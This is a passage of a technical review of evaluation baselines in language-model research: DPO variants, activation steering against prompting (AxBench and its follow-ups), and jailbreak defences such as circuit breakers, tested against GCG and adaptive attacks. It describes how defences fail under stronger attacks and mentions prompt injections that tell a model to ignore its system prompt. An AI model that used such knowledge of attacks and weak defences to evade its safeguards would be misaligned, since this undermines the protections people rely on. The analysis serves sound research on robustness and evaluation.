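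It doesn't show how much the similarity weights add to DPO, because random weights do harm of their own. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, the length-controlled scores were 48.1 for AAO, 45.9 for plain DPO and 36.4 for DPO-Random:

$$48.1 - 36.4 = \underbrace{(48.1 - 45.9)}_{\text{AAO above DPO}} + \underbrace{(45.9 - 36.4)}_{\text{harm from random weights}} = 2.2 + 9.5$$

Most of the gap between AAO and the control arises because the random weights worsen the control's performance. A fairer control would shuffle AAO's own weights among the tokens of each answer, which would keep the same weights and break only their link to similarity.

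AAO also adds two terms to the loss while it trains the small network, and one of them rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, much as SFT does. Li and colleagues don't say whether DPO-Random trained with these terms. If it didn't, some of the gain credited to similarity may come from the extra terms.

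## Steering a model's activations compared with prompting it

New preference methods compete with other training methods, whereas steering competes with prompting, which takes much less work because anyone can ask a model for the desired behaviour in words. Earlier work on steering often left out this comparison. Wu and colleagues cite reviews which found that existing benchmarks covered only a few methods on very small tasks. Their 2025 benchmark, AxBench, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts.

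### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench covers layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2 9B, using the chat versions of both models. Each of these four sites has 500 concepts, taken from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Typical ones are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive half, and the model to be steered wrote the other half. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

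In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept while a method steers it toward the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths. For each concept, they chose the strength that did best on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five, so chance success on the first five did not raise the final score.

GPT-4o-mini judged every answer three times, with a rating of 0, 1 or 2 each time. The ratings cover how well the answer includes the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

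$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}, \qquad \text{or 0 if any rating is 0.}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 have a harmonic mean of $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. An answer that ignores the concept scores 0 even if it is otherwise good, and so does a completely incoherent answer about the right topic. With an ordinary average, ratings of 0, 2 and 2 would still give 1.33, so an unsteered model would score fairly well.

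Wu and colleagues print sample answers from the 9B model. The instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences".

| Method | What the model wrote | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A cheerful but correct explanation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SAE steering | A report on natural selection as a successful event with many attendees | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
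| Supervised steering vector | Word fragments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so a method with an average of 0.165 must have scored zero on at least 83% of its answers.

### The results for steering and for detection

AxBench separately tests detection, which is how well a method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. It measures this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The steering columns in the table below show averages over each model's two layers, and the detection column shows averages over all four layers.

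| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| SFT of all weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.917 |
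| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.912 |
| Word counts | – | – | 0.914 |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector for both tasks at once. A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activations, and its weights also serve as a steering vector. PCA and LAT, two other ways of finding a direction, steered worse than the SAEs.

Prompting scored highest in Wu and colleagues' steering test, but most of its lead comes from the larger model. At 2B, it tied with LoReFT, which they classify as fine-tuning. LoReFT trains small changes to the activations and leaves the weights alone, so a reader who counts it as a representation method would call the 2B result a draw. At 9B, prompting scored well above every other method. The larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not a steering vector.

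The order is reversed for detection, where the three best methods were difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1, with no significant difference between them. A method's rank in one task is therefore a poor guide to its rank in the other. The linear probe detects concepts about as well as any other method, but it steers worse than an SAE feature selected without labels. A direction can separate two sets of texts because it picks up a side effect of the concept, and adding that direction to the model's activations needn't produce the concept itself.

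The baseline to beat depends on the task. For steering it is a prompt, and for detection it is the difference in means, with word counts as a check. The word-count baseline is a simple classifier that uses only the text, not the model's activations. It scored 0.914 on detection because texts that GPT-4o-mini writes about a concept tend to share vocabulary. An SAE feature with a detection score of 0.917 is therefore only slightly better than counting words, and SAE features chosen by their descriptions were far worse, at 0.695.

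### Who had the advantage

Steering had the larger tuning budget at test time, with each vector tried at 14 strengths per concept and the prompt tried only once. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompt, and it was told to make the model refer to the concept even where it seemed out of place. This makes the prompt a stronger baseline than a one-line request. It is also a fair one, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples for the other methods too.

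The choice of training settings, by contrast, may have put steering at a disadvantage. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings for the trainable steering methods by how well those methods detected concepts, then used the same settings for steering. They couldn't do this for LoRA and the other fine-tuning methods, which don't detect concepts. This may have considerably worsened the results of the supervised steering vector, which detected concepts well but produced mostly gibberish when used for steering.

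Some later evidence suggests that steering and detection work best with different settings. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports AxBench scores for small adapters on Gemma-2 2B. For one kind of adapter, increasing the learning rate tenfold raised the steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 and lowered the detection score from 0.607 to 0.571.

The same work reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. For each concept, it used the learning rate with the best steering score on the other 499 concepts. The set-ups may differ in other ways, and the comparison includes no new score for prompting. But if the scores are roughly comparable, AxBench's LoRA baseline was under-tuned, and a well-tuned one would beat prompting's score of 0.71 on the small model.

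SAEs received less supervision than the other steering methods in AxBench. The difference in means, the probe and ReFT-r1 all learned from 144 labelled examples of the concept they had to produce, whereas the SAE feature came only with an automatic description, which AxBench used as the concept. If that description is wrong, the SAE steers toward whatever its feature actually does, but the judge scores it against the description. Prompting doesn't have this problem, because the prompt and the judge use the same description. Wu and colleagues concede that poor labels explain at least part of the weak SAE results. On the 2B model, the SAEs also came from the base version, because none existed for the chat version that AxBench steered.

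To even out the supervision, one variant used the labelled examples to pick, for each concept, the feature that best separated positive from negative texts. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve, so at that point a lack of labels did not seem to be the problem.

### Choosing SAE features by what they do

Labels help much more when they come with a check on the feature's effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, found that most features respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, but few do both. AxBench's labelled variant selected features that respond to the concept in the input, then tested whether they promote it in the output. When Arad and colleagues instead selected features by an output score, which measures a feature's effect on what the model writes, SAE steering improved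 nearly threefold. At layer 31 of the 9B model, SAEs then led all the representation methods, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best one's score. Tripling AxBench's scores for those layers would still give only about 0.4 and 0.6, well below the prompt's 1.07.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to AxBench directly in May 2026. They dropped the automatic descriptions and took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. Their procedure has four steps:

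1. For each post and each SAE feature, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active.
2. Treat a high share as a prediction that the post carries a certain tag, and measure how well these predictions match the users' tags.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score.
4. Keep the 50 best matches of a feature and a tag.

Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma-2 9B at layers 17 and 32 toward tags such as "baseball" and scored the answers using AxBench's method. On several of the 11 forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score of about 0.6 that Wu and colleagues had published for this model, which is more than three times AxBench's figure for SAEs. SAE steering still scored below prompting, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge, although the full title of their paper includes the claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

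As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under the features' old automatic descriptions, and the scores roughly matched AxBench's. This supports the idea that the choice of features matters, and it means their different scoring procedure can't explain the improvement. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so that can't explain it either. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for every concept, so Jørgensen and Hansen misread AxBench when they suggest it was too crude in using one strength for all features.

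The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because nobody trained LoRA on the new concepts. Its score comes from AxBench's concepts, many of which are vague or technical, while the SAE's score comes from short everyday tags chosen because an SAE feature matched them. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun the prompt, and it scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions. LoRA would probably have improved too, and its published score may already have been low.

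Jørgensen and Hansen also omit a more informative baseline, difference in means, which requires only posts with a tag and posts without it. They used the tags to remove the SAE's disadvantage in supervision, but gave the labelled posts to no other method. We therefore still don't know whether an SAE feature steers better than a difference-in-means vector, which could be computed from the same posts in a few minutes. The result may also be specific to Gemma, as the same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

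Their breakdown of the scores implies that most of the remaining gap between steering and prompting lies in relevance and fluency, because the well-chosen SAE features nearly matched the prompt on the concept rating alone. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage". When steered toward "poster", for instance, the model reviewed a symphony concert as though the orchestra had performed posters.

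The judge may widen the gap between prompting and steering. It gave a concept rating of 0 to a steered answer about Spain that contained code with Spanish comments. It also gave a 0 for ornithology to a biography in which Walt Disney began life as a small bird. A prompted model tends to name the concept outright, which makes it easier to spot. A trial with Danish students found no clear bias toward any method, but it was too small to rule one out.

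### Prompting and steering on agent tasks

Few users need a model to work AxBench's concepts into its answers, for example by mentioning rental equipment every time. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) uses more practical targets. It compares an unsteered model, a prompted one and six steering methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B. The prompted baseline states the desired behaviour as an instruction. Four of the steering methods add a single direction, found by difference in means, PCA, LAT or a linear probe. A fifth, ITI, shifts the outputs of 48 selected attention heads. The sixth, SAE steering, was run only on Gemma.

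The simplest test asks for a format, such as an answer in lowercase or in one sentence. The prompted models complied and gave an adequate answer in 90 to 96% of cases, while the best steering method for each model did so in 28 to 39%. No steering method got a model to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". Cai and colleagues chose each method's layer and strength on the same 200 questions they used for the final score, which inflates steering's scores, so prompting's lead is, if anything, understated.

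The agent tasks give the model a request and a set of tools. The model has to call a tool, ask for missing information or say that no tool fits. A follow-up then supplies what was missing, and the model succeeds only if its first decision was right and it now makes the correct call. In the multi-turn version, the tools actually run, and a conversation counts as a success only if every check passes. The table shows success rates in percent, with the best steering method in each row.

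| Task | Model | Unsteered | Prompted | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Qwen | 32.0 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| | Llama | 25.7 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| | Gemma | 38.7 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Decision and follow-up | Qwen | 13.0 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| | Llama | 2.0 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| | Gemma | 20.5 | 45.3 | 26.5 |
| Multi-turn | Qwen | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| | Llama | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| | Gemma | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

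Prompting was clearly better than steering at follow-ups on all three models, probably in part because the steering vector stays on throughout. It keeps pushing the model to ask questions even after the user has answered and the model should call the tool, whereas a prompt can specify when to ask.

Steering did slightly better than prompting in the multi-turn test. Out of 600 conversations, the best steering method succeeded in 63 on Qwen, against 57 for the prompt, and in 7 on Gemma, against 6. Comparing the best of five or six steering methods with a single prompt also favors steering. The Llama result, 42 against 28, deserves more weight because four of the five steering methods beat the prompt, though even the best method there failed in 93% of the conversations.

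In another test, the models judged whether an agent's next command was safe. LAT beat the prompt on Qwen, with 48.3% correct against 46.9%, and on Gemma, with 51.1% against 48.9%. The comparison lacks a constant-answer baseline. Cai and colleagues' label counts show that 187 of the 288 Qwen examples were safe, so calling every command safe would be right 65% of the time. On Gemma's examples it would be right 86% of the time. Accuracy was therefore the wrong measure for ranking these methods, since a useless rule that never catches an unsafe command scores higher than both. Cai and colleagues also report the F1 score for unsafe commands, which penalises missed ones. LAT's F1 score is about one point higher than the prompt's on each model.

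### When a prompt is not a sufficient rival

Prompting is a weak baseline if the desired behaviour is hard to put into words. For example, an instruction to reason well doesn't tell a model how to do it. In the mathematics test of RealControlBench, the prompt lowered Qwen's score on MATH500 problems from 81.4% to 79.3%, and Gemma's from 50.4% to 47.9%. A steering method could therefore beat the prompt without improving on the unmodified model, so the unmodified model is the better baseline here. The best steering methods did beat the unmodified models, by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, or two to nine more correct answers on 280 problems.

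Researchers also steer models to learn what a feature does, without intending to deploy the steered model. If adding a feature's direction makes the model write about baseball, the feature plausibly has something to do with baseball. A prompt can't test that, so the relevant baseline is a random direction or a random feature, like the one Jørgensen and Hansen included.

Sometimes a prompt can serve as the teacher. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method lets the activation $h$ of each token determine its own dose:

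$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ h \cdot \mathbf{u} + b)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and training fits $\mathbf{u}$, $b$ and $\mathbf{z}$ so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The method does not steer tokens for which $h \cdot \mathbf{u} + b$ is negative. The training data can leave out answers on which the prompt failed, so the steered model may outperform the prompted one. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, which would make it an exception to the 2025 result. However, the method needs a working prompt for every behaviour, so the resources spent on the prompt count towards the method's total.

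The most practical objection to prompting is that a user can send a later message telling the model to ignore the system prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte name such prompt injections as a reason to prefer steering, which leaves no instruction in the conversation for the user to contradict. A steering method may therefore be worth using even if it scores lower than prompting on ordinary requests.

AxBench doesn't measure that advantage, because its instructions come from ordinary requests rather than attempts to override the behaviour. A separate test should make the same override attempts on a prompted model and a steered one, and report how often each keeps the behaviour, along with its score without those attempts. The test should also include a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning leaves no instruction to contradict either, and LoRA steered far better than the difference in means even with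 AxBench's settings.

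## Circuit breakers as a new defence and as a later baseline

A defence's score depends on how hard the evaluators attack it as well as on the baseline. Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which turn a model's representations of harmful content away from their original direction, as a new defence in 2024. Two papers from September 2026 used them as a baseline for newer defences. Circuit breakers performed much worse in those papers than in the original.

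### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU. They tested the models without an attack and with each of nine attacks, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. An automatic classifier labelled the answers, and the team checked the labels by hand.

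The baselines were the two undefended models and, for Mistral, a model called R2D2 that was adversarially trained to withstand GCG. GCG is an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request. The table shows attack success rates in percent, followed by two measures of ability and the share of 500 harmless chat requests that each model refused.

| | Mistral, undefended | R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, undefended | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
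|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3, with almost no loss of ability. R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and against requests translated into other languages, but worse in the other eight tests.

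The average attack success rate depends on which attacks are included. Three of the nine attacks need control over more than the text of the prompt, and they succeeded 80 to 91% of the time on undefended Llama 3. When these three are excluded, circuit breakers lower the model's average from 17.8% to 2.4%, a drop of 15.4 points instead of the 34.3 points across all nine.

### What R2D2 can and can't show

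R2D2 had a different starting model from the circuit-breaker models. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced R2D2, built the adversarial training into the SFT stage of Zephyr 7B Beta and left out the DPO stage that normally follows. Zephyr and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 are different chat versions of Mistral 7B. Zou and colleagues list R2D2 under Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, although they note that R2D2 had only SFT.

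R2D2 was also trained on different data, combining attacks with Zephyr's SFT data, while circuit breakers were trained on their own sets of harmful and benign texts.

The drop on MT-Bench from 7.60 to 6.00 therefore does not measure the effect of adversarial training. Zou and colleagues treat it as if it did when they contrast R2D2's decline with the tiny decline from circuit breakers. *HarmBench* is more careful and describes even the finished Zephyr model as "not exactly comparable" to R2D2, because that model was also trained with DPO. On the six knowledge and reasoning tests, R2D2 trails undefended Mistral by 25.3 points in total, but 21.3 of these come from TruthfulQA, and R2D2 scores higher on two of the other five. A gap so concentrated in one test could easily come from the different starting models.

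Measuring how much adversarial training degrades a model's performance would require running Zephyr's SFT stage with and without it. A direct comparison of the two defences would apply both to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. The 2024 experiment supports the narrower claim that a model with circuit breakers resisted most attacks better than the adversarially trained model then available. For Llama 3, there was no adversarially trained model to compare against.

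Tuning also favoured circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues chose the method's settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Using a validation set was sound practice, but nobody tuned R2D2 on the same prompts, and it kept the settings its developers had chosen for a different model. The prompts also stayed the same for every setting tested, so they couldn't show whether a setting would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. The final test partly made up for this, because some of its attacks worked directly on the defended model's internals.

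### Simpler rivals in the same paper

The undefended Mistral model is an easy baseline to beat. The main table labels it "refusal trained", but according to an appendix, Mistral-7B has no trained refusal mechanism, and it complied with 57.8% of the harmful requests without any attack. The paper doesn't include the closest alternative, a model trained on the same texts to refuse.

A safety prompt takes even less effort to apply. Zou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison but included one when they tested Llama 3 as an agent that can call software functions. On 100 harmful requests, the undefended model complied with 58%, the model with a safety prompt with 29%, and the model with circuit breakers with 8%. When the attacker could force the answer to begin with a function call, the rates were 82%, 78% and 14%. The prompt had little effect in this harder case, so it can't account for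 the reduction that circuit breakers achieved there.

The most informative control was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops the answer when it detects harmful content. It was trained on the same data as circuit breakers, and Zou and colleagues set its threshold so that it blocked about as many harmless requests as they did. Across five tests on Mistral, the average attack success rate was 80.6% without a defence, 14.3% with the better of two probes and 11.2% with circuit breakers. On Llama 3, the corresponding rates were 32.6%, 6.8% and 3.1%. Detection alone therefore achieved about 96% of circuit breakers' reduction in attack success on Mistral and 87% on Llama 3. However, the probes had an easier test because the attacks weren't designed to evade them.

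Another control varied the direction in which training pushes harmful representations. On Llama 3, pushing them toward random directions gave an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the published loss, with the same MT-Bench score. On Mistral, the random version was slightly more robust, at 6.1% compared with 7.0%, though Zou and colleagues say random directions generally reduced that model's abilities somewhat. So the exact direction clearly mattered for robustness on only one of the two models.

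"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" also presents Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with an average attack success rate of 0.8% and a higher MT-Bench score than the original. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods, so its results can't be credited to circuit breakers alone.

### The released checkpoint and a retrained copy

Researchers who use circuit breakers as a baseline can download the inventors' model or train a new one. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues did both for Llama 3 in *AnchorRep* (2026). Their own defence, also called AnchorRep, trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model.

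| | Undefended | Released checkpoint | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 6.44 | 7.20 | 6.24 |
| Answers with spurious turn markers | 0 of 160 | 120 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 36 of 160 | 140 of 160 | 34 of 160 |
| Average length of the first answer, in characters | 1,385 | 2,192 | 1,340 |

The released checkpoint seems to be better at chat than the original model, while the retrained copy is slightly worse. Wertheizer and colleagues report that the copy scored 0.18 points below the baseline of 6.42 that they use elsewhere in the paper.

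The higher score probably doesn't reflect better answers. In three quarters of its answers, the released model continued past its natural stopping point with new turns of a conversation with itself. On one coding question, it gave exactly the same answer as the undefended model and then congratulated itself. The judge, a local copy of Llama 3, gave it 9 out of 10 and the undefended model 5.

Wertheizer and colleagues don't establish why the released model fails to stop. They first say that they didn't investigate the cause, then attribute it to a tokenizer misconfiguration. The released model does have a different end-of-text setting, but their account of how this affected training relies on a guess about the training code. The retrained copy also differed in its data and in the layers it targeted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the setting. An easy way to test the score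 itself would be to cut every answer at the first spurious marker and judge it again.

Scores from the two papers can't be compared directly. The undefended Llama 3 model scored 8.05 on MT-Bench in 2024 and 6.44 in 2026, with a different judge. AnchorRep's 6.53 is well below the 8.00 that Zou and colleagues published for circuit breakers, but slightly above its own undefended baseline.

Retraining avoids the stopping problem but raises the question of whether the copy is still the same method. Wertheizer and colleagues say they followed the official recipe, but their settings differ from those in the 2024 paper:

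| | Zou and colleagues | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Layers targeted | 10 and 20 | 18 to 30 |
| Benign training data | Conversations from UltraChat and requests from XSTest, plus refusals for Llama 3 | Benign part of WildGuardMix |
| Scale of the loss, α | 5 for Mistral, 10 for Llama 3 | 10 |

These differences matter because the conclusion against circuit breakers is based on the retrained copies. The retrained copies stopped attacks about as well as AnchorRep did. On Mistral, each method let through about 1% of attack prompts written for other models. The decisive difference was in how often the models answered incoherently when given 1,320 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models with circuit breakers did so for 77.1% of the requests on Llama 3 and 22.1% on Mistral, while those with AnchorRep never did.

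The choice of training data may have contributed. Wertheizer and colleagues used XSTest to train AnchorRep but WildGuardMix to train the rival defences. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it teaches a model to answer such requests normally. When they replaced it with similar requests from WildGuardMix in AnchorRep's training on Mistral, the share of incoherent answers rose from 0% to 29%. Nobody has tested whether XSTest would have fixed the circuit-breaker copy, but Zou and colleagues did train with it.

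A rival defence called CRL gave only incoherent answers on Mistral with the default settings in its code, so Wertheizer and colleagues switched to the settings published in its paper. They could have done the same for circuit breakers when 77.1% of the answers were incoherent.

That figure also overstates how many useful answers the defence destroyed, because undefended Llama 3 already refused 66.0% of these requests and answered only about 34%. With circuit breakers, 77.1% of the answers were incoherent and 17.4% counted as refusals, which leaves between 5.5% and 22.9% usable, depending on how far the two groups overlap. The loss of 11 to 29 percentage points is still serious, and the 2024 paper does not show it. The paper's check for refusals did include a test for incoherent text, but it used ordinary chat requests, which are much less likely to trigger the defence.

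A released checkpoint is the model the inventors built, including any quirks unrelated to the method. By retraining, researchers can give every defence the same starting model and data, but their implementation may be poor. They should therefore check that their copy reproduces the published results under the published conditions before changing the data. Reporting both models takes little extra work because the released one needs no training.

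### When a defence scores below no defence

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) presents a method that identifies the parts of a model that detect harmful requests and produce refusals, then strengthens them by scaling up their weights. The paper compares this method with circuit breakers on 100 GCG prompts, using the automatic classifier Llama Guard as the judge. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

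| | Undefended | Circuit breakers | Chu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 84 | 65 | 99 |
| Mistral | 44 | 74 | 87 |

On Llama 3, circuit breakers lowered the safety rate by 19 points. In the 2024 test, they had cut GCG's success rate on the same model from 44.5% to 2.5%, equivalent to raising the safety rate from 55.5% to 97.5%.

Such a weak baseline enlarges the new method's lead:

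$$99 - 65 = \underbrace{(99 - 84)}_{\text{gain over no defence}} + \underbrace{(84 - 65)}_{\text{baseline below no defence}} = 15 + 19$$

More than half of the 34-point lead exists because circuit breakers, the baseline, did worse than no defence. The 15-point lead over the undefended model is more useful, since anyone can leave a model undefended. Circuit breakers also weren't the strongest competing method. In the same paper, LAT, a form of adversarial training, reached 100% on Llama 3.

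The size of the drop is uncertain. A difference of 19 points on 100 prompts is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts alone probably doesn't explain it. But the undefended model's safety rate under GCG varied from 72% to 84% across the paper's experiments, and averaged 80.2% over five runs. Measured from 72%, the drop would be 7 points, or about one standard error.

The result could be real, since further training can weaken a model's existing refusals and these prompts may have found a gap in the defence. But a faulty set-up could also explain why the defence increased the harm it was trained to prevent, on a model and a type of attack where its inventors reported a large reduction. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to the defence itself, but they don't say which checkpoint or training recipe they used in this comparison. They also describe circuit breakers as steering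 harmful inputs toward a refusal direction, a variant that Zou and colleagues left for future work. The description may just be loose, but it leaves unclear which method they ran.

The judge is another possibility. Zou and colleagues observed that under attack, a model with circuit breakers often begins a harmful answer and then breaks off into meaningless text. A judge that gives weight to the opening might call this unsafe, while it would pass a plain refusal from the undefended model. A few checks would separate these explanations:

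| Check | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Run the released checkpoint on the 2024 test with the 2024 judge | Whether the set-up can reproduce the published 2.5% |
| Compare representations of harmful text with and without the defence | Whether the defence is active; they should diverge from about layer 10 |
| Have people read the 35 answers judged unsafe | Whether they contain usable harmful content or only a harmful opening |
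| Confirm that both models use the correct prompt format and stopping rule | Whether the software around the model changed its behaviour |
| Repeat the test with new seeds and more prompts | How large the drop is, and whether it persists |

The drop is an important finding about circuit breakers if it remains after the published result has been reproduced. If the published result can't be reproduced, the 65% describes only one set-up and shouldn't be used as the method's score. The 30-point rise in the safety rate on Mistral makes it less likely that the defence wasn't applied at all, but there could still be a problem specific to Llama 3.

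### Attacks of equal strength

An attack success rate shows only what the evaluators managed to break. A better attack can raise it, so it is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve:

$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{attacks tried}} \text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\,\in\,\text{all attacks}} \text{ASR}(a)$$

An average success rate across attacks understates the risk from a real attacker, who can choose whichever attack works best. In the 2024 test, attacks on Mistral with circuit breakers succeeded 9.8% of the time on average, but the most effective one succeeded 23.3% of the time. For R2D2, the figures were 31.7% and 68.7%.

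A weak evaluation makes a defence look more robust than it is. If two defences are tested against attacks of different strengths, the difference between their scores may come entirely from the attacks.

Giving every defence the same fixed prompts doesn't solve this, because the prompts were written against particular models, and a defence may block them without being hard to break. The two 2026 papers show how much this can matter. On Mistral, AnchorRep let through about 1% of the fixed GCG prompts. When Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG directly against the defended model, 40% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 76% on the undefended model. Chu and colleagues' method kept Mistral safe on 87% of the fixed prompts but on only 62% of prompts written against the modified model.

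Neither paper reports a corresponding figure for circuit breakers. The 62% is below the 74% circuit breakers scored on Mistral in the same paper, but the 74% comes from the fixed prompts, so it is unknown how the two defences rank under equally strong attacks.

The problem extends beyond these two papers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, using stronger attacks tailored to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

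Equal strength means that attackers get the same access, the same number of attempts and the same opportunity to adapt to each defence, including the baseline. Researchers know their own defence best and may attack it more cleverly than they attack its rivals, which would make it look worse. They may also attack only their own defence adaptively, as in both 2026 papers, and then the adaptive result can be compared only with the undefended model. Attacking each defence anew takes more work than reusing a file of prompts. If that is too much work for every rival, researchers should at least do it for the strongest one, with the same judge and the same harmless requests for both defences.

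## Safety papers that measure both kinds of method

Binary-feedback methods such as KTO and representation methods such as circuit breakers can both make a model refuse harmful requests. A developer choosing between them would want each applied to the same model and tested against the same attacks. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this but do not compare the two families directly. Each trains a model for safety and also measures or changes its internal representations.

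### The rivals in four studies

Each study introduces a new method:

- KLDO is a loss for binary labels. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, compared it with DPO, KTO and BCO and measured how each changed the model's representations of prompts.
- CRAFT is for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, use reinforcement learning with three rewards. One is for a hidden state close to those of known safe reasoning, one is for a safe final answer, and one is for agreement between the two.
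- SafeSteer starts from a steered model. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, add a refusal direction to a model's activations and train an unsteered copy to imitate the result, but only in how it uses 50 tokens typical of refusals.
- JPU trains on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, keep searching for prompts that still work, trace the connections that carry them towards a harmful answer, and retrain those connections to produce refusals.

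| Rival | KLDO study | CRAFT study | SafeSteer study | JPU study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Representations only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt | No | No | Only as a teacher | No |
| SFT | No | Four versions | No | One version |
| DPO or another preference method | DPO | One, called IPO | DPO and others | No |
| KTO or BCO | Both | No | No | No |
| Steering | No | No | Only as a teacher | No |
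| Circuit breakers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Latent adversarial training | No | No | No | No |
| Where the rivals' settings came from | Trained anew, one setting for all losses | Trained anew with published settings | Trained anew, with DPO's data mix taken from earlier work | Attacks and test data follow an earlier paper |

The IPO method in the CRAFT study replaces unsafe reasoning steps and learns from the resulting preference pairs. It is unrelated to the DPO variant also called IPO.

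The JPU study comes closest to comparing the two families. It tests circuit breakers alongside Safe Unlearning, which lowers the probability of answers labelled harmful and trains the model to refuse. Under a mixture of jailbreaks on Llama 3, 14.8% of attacks succeeded with circuit breakers and 15.7% with Safe Unlearning, compared with 16.4% with no defence.

Some of the rival defences' scores in the JPU study may come from a different test. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a refusal rate measured on it should be a multiple of 0.4%. This holds for all the rates reported for the starting models and JPU, but not for nine of the ten reported for the rivals. Llama 3 refused 1.6% of prompts with JPU and 5.1% with the next-best defence, and a different set of prompts could affect that gap.

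### What the missing rivals leave untested

When a study omits a competing method, its reported gain may still be real, but another explanation remains open. The SafeSteer study contains enough data to show how well a prompt might have performed. Li and colleagues considered a system prompt as an alternative teacher and measured how often prompted models complied with harmful requests on seven benchmarks, but they compared the prompt only with the steered teacher. The table compares it with the finished method, using average attack success rates in percent.

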